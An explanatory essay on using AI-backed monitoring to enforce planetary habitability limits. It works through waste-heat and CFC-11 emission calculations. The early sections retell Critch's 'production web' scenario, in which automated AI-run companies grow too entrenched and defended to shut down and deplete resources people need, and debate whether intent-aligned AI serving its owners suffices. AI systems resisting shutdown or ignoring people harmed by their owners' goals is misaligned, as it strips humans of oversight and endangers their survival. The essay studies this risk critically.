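# Using aligned AI to monitor and enforce limits that keep the Earth habitable

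## The danger and the proposed answer

Governments, alone or in a coalition, could direct AI systems to watch for and stop industrial activity that makes the Earth less habitable for people. The proposal responds to researchers who fear that an economy of many competing AI-run companies could use up the air, water and land that people need, even if no single system seizes power.

The proposal calls for an enforcer and a director to protect habitability limits, which are measurable maximums or minimums for physical quantities, such as added heat or atmospheric oxygen, beyond which people cannot live safely. The enforcer is the whole arrangement of AI systems, sensors, legal powers and physical means that finds and ends breaches of these limits. The director is the government, coalition or other body whose instructions the enforcer follows. No such enforcer exists, and the danger that would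 justify building one has so far appeared only in stories and arguments.

### The production web

Later writers retell a story by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines a multipolar world, where many AI systems and their owners hold power and none dominates. Humanity dies out, but no one person or machine causes it.

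The scenario starts with several technology companies selling "management assistant" programs that read a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can hand over almost all their work and let the software manage the staff directly. Companies that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry, and in some companies it replaces the chief executive.

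Companies that are almost fully automated then negotiate and close deals faster than companies that wait for people, and a small economy forms among them in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. They are joined by new "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything from raw materials and electricity. Together these companies can keep operating without input from anyone outside the group, which Critch calls a production web. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

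Nearly everybody is better off at this point, which is a large part of the trouble. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they settle their accounts in digital currencies, and auditors lose their paper trail. Lawyers also struggle to hold the companies to account, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers have never had so much for so little money. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

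By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, nobody can switch off the facilities, because they are everywhere, well defended, and involved in supplying basic needs. The companies no longer have a reason to please anyone, and resources that are essential to people but not to machines gradually run out. Critch names arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. He gives no mechanism, such as which process would consume the oxygen, and no rates, which an enforcer would need.

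Critch tells the story four ways. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies. In the fastest version, the companies exist only as software, and early in the second year they begin to cover the planet with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more a day until its resources run out.

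All four stories end the same way. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same result whoever carries out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler hurries to catch up. In the economy, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough, since others would carry the process forward. The stories do not show that the ending is robust, because Critch wrote all four and chose how they end. His claim about competition is more solid. For example, when a regulator closes one polluting plant, its customers remain, and a rival can take their orders.

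Later versions of the story clarify some of what the first left vague. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks that Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ends the story when people must decide when and how to physically shut the web down. In the best case, the shutdown succeeds but brings decades of economic dislocation, perhaps with famine. In the worst, people fight the automated companies or die before they can organise a defence. The paper cites the fossil fuel industry as a precedent, since people built it and now find it very hard to close or even regulate. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the production web eventually stops needing human customers, which oil companies have always needed.

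*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes the most concrete mechanism. In region after region, landowners earn more by covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than by growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines also rises in some places. Nobody intends to kill anyone, but most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects. This seems much easier to believe than the loss of the oxygen, because it requires only that land goes to the highest bidder and that people are outbid.

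The automated companies would have some reason to look after the planet themselves, since they too could run short of resources. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), which predates Critch's story, grants that automated firms might coordinate to deal with shared resource limits, but argues that this gives them no reason to cede resources for people's use when doing so doesn't help their own growth. A cartel of such firms might ration copper carefully but fail to protect drinking water, so people would have to set the limits that matter to them.

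### Why aligning each system may not be enough

The obvious response is to build AI that does what people want, but the result depends heavily on which people. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, defined alignment narrowly in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) and again in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He calls a system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. Such a system can still make mistakes. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its owner wants them is aligned even if the owner turns out to want something else. The definition also considers only the wishes of the person or body the system works for, and leaves out other people affected by what it does, such as a family living downwind of a factory.

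Critch's worry concerns that gap. A company's automated chief executive might check in regularly with the board so that the directors can correct it. The check-ins slow the company down and it loses contracts to rivals that skip them, so the board tells the chief executive to go ahead without them. The chief executive may well warn that its decisions will drift away from what the directors would have chosen, but they tell it to proceed anyway, and it follows their instructions at each step. Every board would rather that all boards slowed down, but any board that did so alone would lose contracts to its rivals.

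This kind of trap is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Critch and Russell place it under "multi/multi delegation", their term for many people handing tasks to many AI systems. Even if every owner had a perfectly obedient machine, the machines could still undo one another's work. On this view, the owners need an agreement among themselves, which making the machines more obedient would not provide.

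Christiano replied that an AI chief executive whose decisions end in its shareholders' deaths is plainly misaligned, and that an aligned one would explain the danger to its board in time to get help. Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-run risks of AI, argued that aligned advisers would give governments the same warning. He thought the leading powers could restrain companies and smaller countries, and would do so to save their own lives. Critch doubted that rival powers would reach the necessary agreement.

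The two sides partly disagree about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so an AI chief executive that keeps its board content from one decision to the next counts as fairly well aligned. Christiano counts the same AI as an alignment failure. Shulman's point does not depend on which definition is used. The enforcer proposal continues from his point and deals with what happens after a warning reaches a head of government. Somebody must then work out which industrial plants are doing the damage, prove it to people who would rather not believe it, and shut the plants down.

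### Many small harms

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation under the present world order. He calls that order the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes on their own territory, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and many actors follow their own interest. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

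He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into types, of which Type-2b resembles the production web. In a Type-2b world, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. His example is "worse global warming". Suppose the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faced a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of the roughly 3°C now expected. Nobody in that world would have a doomsday device, but people driving cars and chopping down a few trees would be enough to cause the devastation.

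Bostrom uses a small calculation to show why appeals to conscience will not help much. In it, an action saves each person who takes it a fraction X of a year's income, and civilisation is lost if half the world's population takes it. Hardly anyone takes it when X is zero, but more people do as X rises, and Bostrom thinks half would do so at a small value of X, perhaps under 1 per cent. If people became twice as altruistic, and this threshold rose from 1 per cent to 2, that would prevent the loss only if the private gain happened to fall between 1 and 2 per cent. The figures are guesses, as he makes fairly clear, but the reasoning does not depend on them. An automated company that competes on price would presumably take the action for a smaller gain than a person who cares about neighbours and grandchildren.

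This calls for stronger global governance as well as better policing. Bostrom says that with perfect surveillance, each state could enforce any environmental rule it chose to adopt. But enough states would still have to adopt the rule, and each does better if the others bear the cost of the cuts. Only an institution that can compel every state to do its part can reliably solve this problem. He sees less need to watch individuals in this case than in others, because dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape detection. He lists grave dangers in both surveillance and global government, and declines to say whether the protection is worth them.

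The argument for governance above the level of the state applies rather well to the production web, but the relaxed approach of punishing polluters afterwards applies badly. That approach works when the damage builds up slowly and a court can still reach the polluter. In Critch's story, the companies have become too well defended for a court to reach, and in the version with self-multiplying factories, there is hardly any time left to punish anyone after the damage is done. An enforcer for such an economy would have to act while the damage was still small, which means acting on weaker evidence.

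### What an enforcer would have to do

Stopping a harmful activity takes five steps.

1. Define a limit. The director has to pick a physical quantity, a threshold, and the area to which the threshold applies. "Do not harm people" is no use here, because no instrument measures it.
2. Detect a breach. Someone has to notice that the quantity is moving the wrong way, and trace the change to a place and an actor. The tracing is called attribution.
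3. Verify the facts. Independent evidence has to confirm the finding, since the accused operator holds most of the records and has every reason to dispute it.
4. Decide. A person or body with authority has to order a response, and take the blame if the finding was wrong.
5. Stop the activity. This could mean a court order that the operator obeys, a cut power supply, or force.

Critch's fictional governments fail at all five. Their law sets a standard for consumer prices but not for breathable air. Their auditors have no audit trail, so they can neither find the harm nor confirm it. In the version where citizens demand a shutdown, officials see no way to carry it out without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so they do not order it. Even if they did, the facilities could resist.

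Doing one step well does not make up for doing another badly. A satellite network that finds every illegal well saves no water if the coalition behind it cannot agree to act. The damage also continues during every step except the first, which the director can finish in advance. The response lag is the time from the start of a violation until it stops. Better AI might shorten the analysis from months to hours, but a council that needs two years to vote still adds two years to the lag.

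Detailed published designs for a system that does all this are scarce. The idea mostly appears in replies, like Shulman's, and as a passing element in broader plans. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out solutions. They note that any means of preventing such a catastrophe involves the power to prevent it "existing somewhere, whether centralized or decentralized", and that where it should sit is a political question outside their paper. Critch and Russell call for one or more institutions that can view the world's computing and communications as a whole, and that regularly assess whether humanity could still shut down or redirect what they call the algorithmic economy. Their proposal covers a good part of detection but leaves open who would order a shutdown and how they would carry it out.

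*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does describe an AI enforcer, in a single paragraph. In one of its scenarios, an American company builds a superhuman AI in the 2030s, solves the main technical problems of alignment, and sets the system to run a global monitoring regime. Even if a superintelligence designs it, the regime needs trust, political support, and years of development work that can't be done in parallel. But its purpose is to prevent the development of misaligned AI, so it would not cover a well-aligned AI that drains an aquifer for its owner.

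Writers on the environment, by contrast, propose limits but no enforcer. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, argues that AI speeds up environmental harm while spreading responsibility so widely that nobody is held accountable. It calls for a precautionary global framework that keeps AI development within planetary boundaries, which are scientifically defined safe ranges for nine Earth-system processes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) names two tools for the same purpose: caps on the energy or materials that producers or consumers may use, and Pigouvian taxes, which charge polluters for the damage they cause others. Both are ordinary tools of government, and they need an authority that can measure what a factory uses and make its owner pay.

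## Turning habitability into limits that can be enforced

An enforceable limit needs a measurable quantity, a threshold set some way short of disaster, and a decision by the director about how much of the total each actor may use. Scientists have made real progress on the quantities and thresholds. Sharing out the total means deciding who gives up what, and governments have agreed on that for only a few substances.

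### Planetary boundaries

The Earth scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues published the planetary boundaries framework in 2009. Scientists track each of its nine processes with one or two "control variables", 13 in all, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*. For climate change, these are the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and radiative forcing, the extra heating per square metre that greenhouse gases cause.

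According to *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (Jahnke, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a control variable has to matter to the Earth system as a whole, there has to be evidence that it destabilises that system or wears down its resilience, and people have to be able to measure it, preferably worldwide. Some variables can't be measured directly and need a proxy. For genetic diversity, for example, scientists use the number of extinctions per million species-years. A law would have to set its limit on the proxy, and an operator could stay within that limit while still doing the damage the proxy is meant to track.

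Each variable has a safe range, a zone of increasing risk and a high-risk zone. The Planetary Health Check (2026), which the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research released on 21 September, found seven of the nine boundaries breached. These are the same seven as in 2025, and all of them are getting worse. The readings below come from a companion site by Globaia (2026).

| Process | 2026 reading | Zone |
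|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 426 parts per million of carbon dioxide; forcing of 3.1 watts per square metre | High risk |
| Nutrient flows | 165 million tonnes of nitrogen and 18.2 million tonnes of phosphorus a year | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | 100 extinctions per million species-years; people take 21% of natural plant growth | High risk |
| Novel entities (synthetic chemicals and materials) | No single reading | High risk |
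| Freshwater | River flows disturbed on 22.6% of land, soil moisture on 22% | Increasing risk |
| Land use | 64% of original forest remains | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of 2.85 | Increasing risk |
| Aerosols | Difference of 0.06 in haze between the hemispheres | Safe |
| Ozone layer | 286 Dobson units | Safe |

The framework measures how far the Earth has moved from the conditions of the Holocene, the mild period of about 11,700 years in which people took up farming and built cities. It does not estimate when people would die out. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* that carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in 1987. The world has gained more than three billion people since then. Thompson quotes the Earth scientist Katherine Richardson, who compares a breach to high blood pressure,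 which makes a heart attack more likely but does not guarantee one.

The boundaries therefore work better as an early alarm than as a trigger for force. A director that ordered its enforcer to stop every breach would have to start with the farms and power stations that keep people alive today. Behind the boundaries there should be a second, much more drastic limit. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* similarly describes the boundary as a buffer zone in front of a critical threshold, where the change becomes irreversible.

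Researchers have some idea of where that second limit lies for heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gathers three candidates from earlier work. Rapid warming of about 6°C might collapse biodiversity worldwide. At about 12°C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. At about 42°C of warming, the planet would begin to lose its water. Harvests and governments would probably fail well before warming reached 12°C, so a survival limit needs a wide margin too.

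### A worked limit: waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Even an economy that emitted no carbon would warm the planet this way if it grew large enough, so waste heat is a natural limit for an economy of machines.

Balbi and Lingam put world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours. That is an average of 20.5 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres. One watt per square metre would be 510 terawatts, about 25 times 2022 use. At 2 per cent growth a year, the average since 1800, energy use would reach that level in about 160 years.

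One watt per square metre is a reasonable first threshold for waste heat because it is also the planetary boundary for radiative forcing. Greenhouse gases already cause three times that much forcing, so a director would have to set a separate limit for waste heat or allow none.

To turn heat into warming, Balbi and Lingam balance the energy that reaches the Earth's surface against the energy that leaves it. For small amounts of added heat, their result is:

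ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q / [(1 − A) × S]

Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ the present average temperature (288 kelvin), Q the added heat per square metre, A the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3) and S the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). Each watt of added heat per square metre warms the Earth by about 0.3°C. The table applies the full version of the formula to the three survival thresholds.

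| Warming | Added heat (W/m²) | World energy use (TW) | Doublings from 2022 | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | 1 | 510 | 4.6 | 160 |
| 6°C | 20 | 10,400 | 9.0 | 315 |
| 12°C | 42 | 21,500 | 10.0 | 350 |
| 42°C | 172 | 87,900 | 12.1 | 420 |

The formula is crude and probably underestimates the warming, since it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Balbi and Lingam checked it against detailed climate simulations, which gave between a fifth and a half more warming. This hardly changes the dates, because even an error of a factor of two would move each threshold by only one doubling.

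The same property makes the safety margin look larger than it is. The gap between a possible collapse of biodiversity and large regions becoming too hot for people is 11,000 terawatts, more than 500 times the world's current power use, but an economy of that size would cross it in a single doubling. It makes more sense to set the margin in doublings than in terawatts, though each doubling provides less time as the economy grows faster.

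The limit also has to apply to added heat rather than energy use, because energy sources differ in how much heat they add. Nuclear and fossil power add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost none directly. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected, which in the ideal case is 30 per cent of the energy they collect. A cap on energy use would be easier to meter, but it would penalize a solar-powered company for heat it doesn't produce.

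### The claim of a 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary and warn that the global ecosystem will collapse in about 6.5 years without drastic change. To get this figure, they multiply the 0.3°C that they say remains before warming reaches 1.5°C by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree, which gives 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They then divide that by the 2.19 × 10²² joules the Earth now gains each year.

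The division is right, but it has nothing to do with AI. Zhu and Zhu themselves describe the result as the course of events without AI. The yearly gain is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Greenhouse gases cause most of this imbalance. Heat from all human energy use equals about 3 per cent of it, and eliminating that heat immediately would lengthen the countdown by about ten weeks.

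Zhu and Zhu also describe a future in which heat from computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. For that to happen, AI would have to give off an average of 200 to 430 terawatts, starting now, which is 10 to 21 times the world's total energy use. The end point is also doubtful, because they treat 1.5°C as the trigger for irreversible collapse, while in the planetary boundaries framework, such levels mean rising risk.

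The proposed measure would be hard to enforce. It takes the new heat from AI and subtracts the heat that AI saves by making the rest of the economy more efficient. Meters can't measure that saving because it depends on what would have happened without AI, and the company seeking credit for it would presumably supply the estimate. A limit on waste heat from all machines would cover the same danger without relying on such an estimate.

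### Oxygen, water and land

Critch lists oxygen among the resources that run out, but a rough calculation suggests it would be among the last to go. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses up roughly 39 billion tonnes a year, or 0.003 per cent. American workplace rules class air as oxygen-deficient below 19.5 per cent oxygen; the normal level is 20.9. Reaching that limit would mean using up about a fifteenth of the oxygen in the air, which would take some 2,000 years at the present rate of burning. The limit is also cautious, since people in El Alto, a Bolivian city about 4,000 metres up, live with roughly 40 per cent less oxygen in each breath than people at sea level.

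An economy that burned enough fuel to lower oxygen to 19.5 per cent of the air would exceed other limits long before oxygen fell that far. The burning would produce enough carbon dioxide to add about 10,000 parts per million to the air. Even if only half of it stayed there, the concentration would be more than ten times today's. Burning also releases about 13 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of oxygen used, so using up a fifteenth of the oxygen in ten years would add more than 6 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. An enforcer that kept heat and carbon dioxide within their limits would protect the oxygen with almost no extra effort. The exception would be an industry that removed oxygen without burning anything, for example by oxidising vast amounts of rock, but it is hard to see why machines would do this on the necessary scale.

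Limits on fresh water and farmland, at the other extreme, have to apply to a river basin or a farming district. A handful of companies could drain one aquifer and ruin the region that drinks from it without visibly changing any global measurement. These local limits could start to restrict use within a few years.

Watching one limit closely also does not protect against crossing the others. *Ecological limits* recounts how the modellers behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s report to the Club of Rome, found that their simulated world economy collapsed when it ran out of non-renewable resources. Critics objected that the true stock was larger, so the modellers doubled it. The simulated economy then grew further and collapsed from pollution.

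### Dividing a limit among actors

A limit on the whole Earth doesn't bind anyone until someone divides it into smaller limits, such as one for each factory. This is fairly simple for flows such as nitrogen and heat, because they add up, so a regulator can set each factory a limit in tonnes or watts. The extinction rate and the acidity of the ocean can't be divided this way, so the director has to trace them back to something a factory does, such as emitting carbon dioxide, and limit that.

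In their work on chemicals, Jahnke and colleagues divide what a regulator can measure into pressure (how much industry produces), state (how much has built up in water, soil and animals) and impact (what it does to living things). Production figures are available early and are the easiest to act on, but they are a poor guide to harm. Measurements of impact are much closer to the harm, but they come late, and because thousands of substances are mixed together, the harm can rarely be traced to one company. An enforcer would do best to hold companies to limits on production and use the measurements of impact to correct those limits.

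The remaining question is how to divide the 510 terawatts. If every person had an equal right to them, each would get about 62 kilowatts, compared with a world average of 2.5 today. If shares followed present use, the countries and companies that use the most now would keep their lead. An auction would raise money for the director, but automated companies could outbid people, which is how people starve in Critch and Tsimerman's version of the story. Equal shares per company would be even worse, because a company could get more by founding subsidiaries.

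Giving the rights to people, who could lease them to companies for a year at a time, would avoid some of this. Companies would have to keep paying people even after they no longer needed their labour. But a hungry person might lease away the water for next year's crop, so the director would also need to set aside a minimum of land and water that nobody could sell or lease.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is one encouraging precedent. It limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer by giving each country a schedule of cuts from its own past level, with extra years for developing countries. The ozone layer is recovering, though the recovery has slowed, according to the 2026 assessment. The treaty dealt with a few substances from a few manufacturers, most of which could sell a substitute, whereas there is no substitute for heat and very little for farmland.

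### Hazards that nobody has listed

People used the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer for decades before anyone suspected they were doing harm. Any list of limits will miss some dangers in the same way, and it will miss more in an economy that invents new materials quickly.

The history of the planetary boundary for novel entities shows how difficult it is to set a limit that can be enforced. Researchers first judged the boundary breached because industry was releasing new substances faster than anyone could test them. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues quantified the boundary by setting the safe amount of untested substances at zero. Jahnke and colleagues think zero is unworkable. Companies have registered more than 350,000 chemicals for production and use, societies depend on many of them, and a limit that everybody breaks doesn't help a regulator decide which breach to deal with first.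 Jahnke and colleagues would accept some uncertainty and concentrate on keeping the combined stress below a level that erodes the Earth system's resilience.

They also suggest a measurement that doesn't need a list of substances. Laboratories can expose living cells to an extract of river water and record the combined effect of everything in it, including compounds nobody has identified. An enforcer could use such a test to detect a hazard before anyone knew which substance was responsible, although someone would still have to identify it.

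Engineered organisms also need a different kind of limit because they reproduce. A limit in tonnes doesn't work when a gram released today could later grow to a million tonnes. Jahnke and colleagues would move them to the boundary for biosphere integrity for this reason, but that boundary is measured by extinctions and lost plant growth, which appear only after the damage has spread. The workable limit is probably a ban on releasing any amount of an organism until someone has tested it.

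A director could instead impose a general duty not to endanger habitability, and let the enforcer decide what breaches it. American workplace law combines specific limits, such as 19.5 per cent for oxygen, with a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. A general duty covers dangers that the rule-writers didn't foresee. But it is vague, and it would be far vaguer for habitability than for workplace hazards such as unguarded machines. A company couldn't know in advance whether it was complying, and a director could use the duty against almost any rival.

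Breaking a fixed limit could justify shutting a plant down, while a suspected breach of the general duty would justify only an order to stop expanding until independent tests were complete. Such an order would fail against a hazard that spreads by itself after release, but for most chemicals and industrial processes it would allow time for testing and limit the damage from a false alarm.

### Building the limits into every AI system

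The alternative to the outside enforcer assumed so far is to give the limits to the AI systems that run the companies. Writers on sustainability use names such as "Earth alignment" and "planet-centred AI" for the broad idea that AI should serve both its users and the stability of the planet. Proposals range from voluntary principles for developers to fixed rules inside the software.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives the most developed economic version. It proposes replacing optimising with satisficing, which means stopping once a result is good enough. An AI manager built this way would fill its orders and leave the rest of the river alone. The paper defines "good enough" using the Doughnut, a diagram that puts a floor of basic human needs inside a ceiling of planetary boundaries. It also favours AI that works as a tool over AI that acts on its own. It calls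 for caps on resources as well because of the rebound effect, in which a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more, and the savings disappear. Without caps, an AI system that ran every plant as efficiently as possible could still help push total resource use over the limit.

Built-in limits have two advantages. An AI system that designs a factory can calculate the factory's heat and waste before construction starts, while an outside observer may have to wait for the damage. If the system refuses at that stage, enforcing the limit also requires no inspectors, trial or force.

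But the system can measure only its own factory's heat, not that of ten thousand others, so someone still has to add up the world's emissions and tell it what share it may use. It would also sometimes have to refuse its owner to protect strangers, which intent alignment in Christiano's sense does not require. Owners would therefore have a reason to buy a more compliant system, and if the developer had released the model openly, they could retrain it themselves.

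The outcome then depends on how many developers comply. Suppose that AI systems with built-in limits run 99 per cent of the economy and hold its energy use steady, while energy use in the other 1 per cent keeps doubling. The world then reaches 510 terawatts after about 11 doublings, compared with 4.6 if everyone grows, so near-perfect compliance delays that point by between six and seven doublings. At 2 per cent growth, the delay is more than two centuries, which is ample time to find the holdouts. If the holdouts' energy use doubles every year, the delay is less than seven years, and for the first few years they would be too small to show up in any global measurement.

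## Detecting harmful activity from outside and tracing its source

Companies that break a limit will not report themselves, and some will falsify the records they hand over. An enforcer therefore needs evidence it can collect without their help, such as air samples, satellite images and ship tracks.

The best test of such evidence so far involved CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical that someone kept making after every country had agreed to stop. Scientists discovered this from air samples, most taken far from any factory, and traced a large share of the emissions to eastern China. The case shows that outside evidence can prove a lot, but slowly. The tracing was published in 2019, about six years after emissions began to rise.

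### From a concentration to an emission estimate

Sunlight breaks CFC-11 down high in the atmosphere, but very slowly. If all emissions stopped, the concentration would fall by about 2 per cent a year. A slower fall means that new gas is replacing some of what the sunlight destroys, and a short formula gives the amount:

E = k × (dC/dt + C/τ)

- E is the amount released worldwide in a year, in gigagrams (Gg). One gigagram is 1,000 tonnes.
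- C is the average concentration, in parts per trillion.
- dC/dt is the yearly change in C, which is negative when the concentration falls.
- τ is the lifetime, the average time the gas survives in the atmosphere. C/τ is therefore the amount destroyed each year.
- k converts a concentration into a mass. The atmosphere holds about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams, so one part per trillion comes to about 24.3 Gg.

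This is a one-box model, which treats the whole atmosphere as a single well-mixed box. This simplification is crude but works for a gas that lasts for decades. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (Dhomse et al., 2019) used such a model and found good agreement with a more detailed one.

Between 2002 and 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 averaged roughly 246 parts per trillion and fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 57.5 years, so sunlight destroyed about 4.3 parts per trillion a year, and emissions must have replaced 2.2 of that, or 53 Gg a year. Between 2014 and 2018, the concentration averaged about 230 parts per trillion and fell by only 1.1 a year. Sunlight destroyed 4.0 parts per trillion a year, so emissions replaced 2.9, or 70 Gg a year.

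*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) gives a best estimate of 52 years for the lifetime of CFC-11, with a range of 43 to 67. The table repeats the calculation for all three values.

| Lifetime (years) | Emissions 2002–2012 (Gg a year) | Emissions 2014–2018 (Gg a year) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 88 | 103 | 15 |
| 52 | 64 | 81 | 17 |
| 57.5 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
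| 67 | 38 | 57 | 19 |

The choice of lifetime more than doubles the estimate for the earlier period but hardly affects the estimated rise. An enforcer using this method could be fairly sure that emissions had risen but quite unsure of the total. The estimate of the rise depends on measuring the decline in concentration precisely, since an error of 0.1 parts per trillion a year shifts it by 2.4 Gg.

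### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries stopped producing CFC-11 by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Old insulating foam and cooling equipment still contained a lot of it. Scientists expected these stores, called "banks", to leak a little less each year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported on 16 May 2018, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They used measurements from the US government's network of remote stations and a model with three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. They estimated emissions of 54 ± 3 Gg a year in 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg a year in 2014–2016, a rise of 13 ± 5 Gg a year, or 25 ± 13 per cent. A one-box model gives a slightly larger figure,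 but a difference of less than 0.2 parts per trillion a year in the rate of decline would account for the gap.

Researchers first had to rule out an innocent explanation for the slower decline in CFC-11. The gas breaks down in the stratosphere, so if less air moved up there for a few years, less of the gas would be destroyed and its decline would slow without any new emissions. Montzka was already presenting the slowdown at conferences in 2016, when it was still unclear whether emissions or winds were the cause.

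Two other observations made increased emissions a much more likely explanation. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, and simulations that held emissions constant did not reproduce this. After 2012, autumn readings of CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which had varied together since at least 2009.

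Even so, Montzka and colleagues warned that the winds might account for up to half of the apparent rise. Later work with better wind corrections found this unlikely and put the rise at 13 ± 7 Gg a year. An independent network of stations confirmed the rise, though estimates from the two networks differed, at 11 ± 3 and 17 ± 3 Gg a year.

The remaining possible source was the banks, the CFC-11 still held in products such as old foam. For old foam to explain the rise, the share leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years, which Montzka and colleagues considered improbable. They concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, later estimated that the banks were larger than scientists had thought, but found that they still could not explain the increase after 2012.

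### Following the wind back to the source

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country or province was responsible. To find that out, researchers needed a station close enough to detect separate plumes of polluted air. They had two, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and one on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

A wind model connects each plume to the ground it passed over. Researchers release thousands of simulated particles at the station and run the recorded weather backwards. They count how long the particles spend near the ground in each square of a map. The result shows how much a kilogram emitted in any square would have raised the station's reading at that hour.

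With enough readings, they can work out the emissions from this equation:

y = Hx + e

Here y is the list of readings above the normal background, x the unknown emissions from each square, H the table of sensitivities from the wind model, and e the error. A small source nearby and a large one further upwind can produce the same reading. But the wind changes direction, so readings taken over several years cover different combinations of squares. Many emissions maps may still fit the readings almost equally well, so the researchers start with a rough guess, such as emissions spread evenly over land, and adjust it until it matches the readings.

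*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, May 2019) reports that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The researchers name Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces as the main source in their plain-language account for Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

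Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to the region. Chipperfield and colleagues later gave 60 ± 40 per cent, which is anywhere from a fifth of the rise to all of it. These estimates were enough to justify an inspection, but they would be a weak basis for a penalty in proportion to the damage.

Nobody has traced the rest of the rise, because few parts of the world have a monitoring station downwind. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma can measure emissions only from eastern China, where about 35 per cent of the country's people live. The station at Shangdianzi, in China, has had no usable CFC-11 measurements since mid-2011 because of local contamination.

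The method also traced the source only to a region, not to a factory or an owner. Chinese inspectors searched for the producers in late 2018 and 2019 and found far less production than the air measurements implied.

### The fall, and what remained uncertain

Emissions then dropped quickly, to 52 ± 10 Gg in 2019. That was 18 ± 6 Gg less than in 2018 and about the same as before the rise. Emissions from eastern China were 10 ± 3 Gg a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017, which accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global drop. Two papers reported this in February 2021, more than a year after the fall.

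Exposure probably helped stop the violators. The treaty's members demanded an investigation in November 2018, and China tightened its enforcement. But eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did, so production may have begun to decline before the first paper came out. An enforcer that also watched for carbon tetrachloride might notice a factory sooner.

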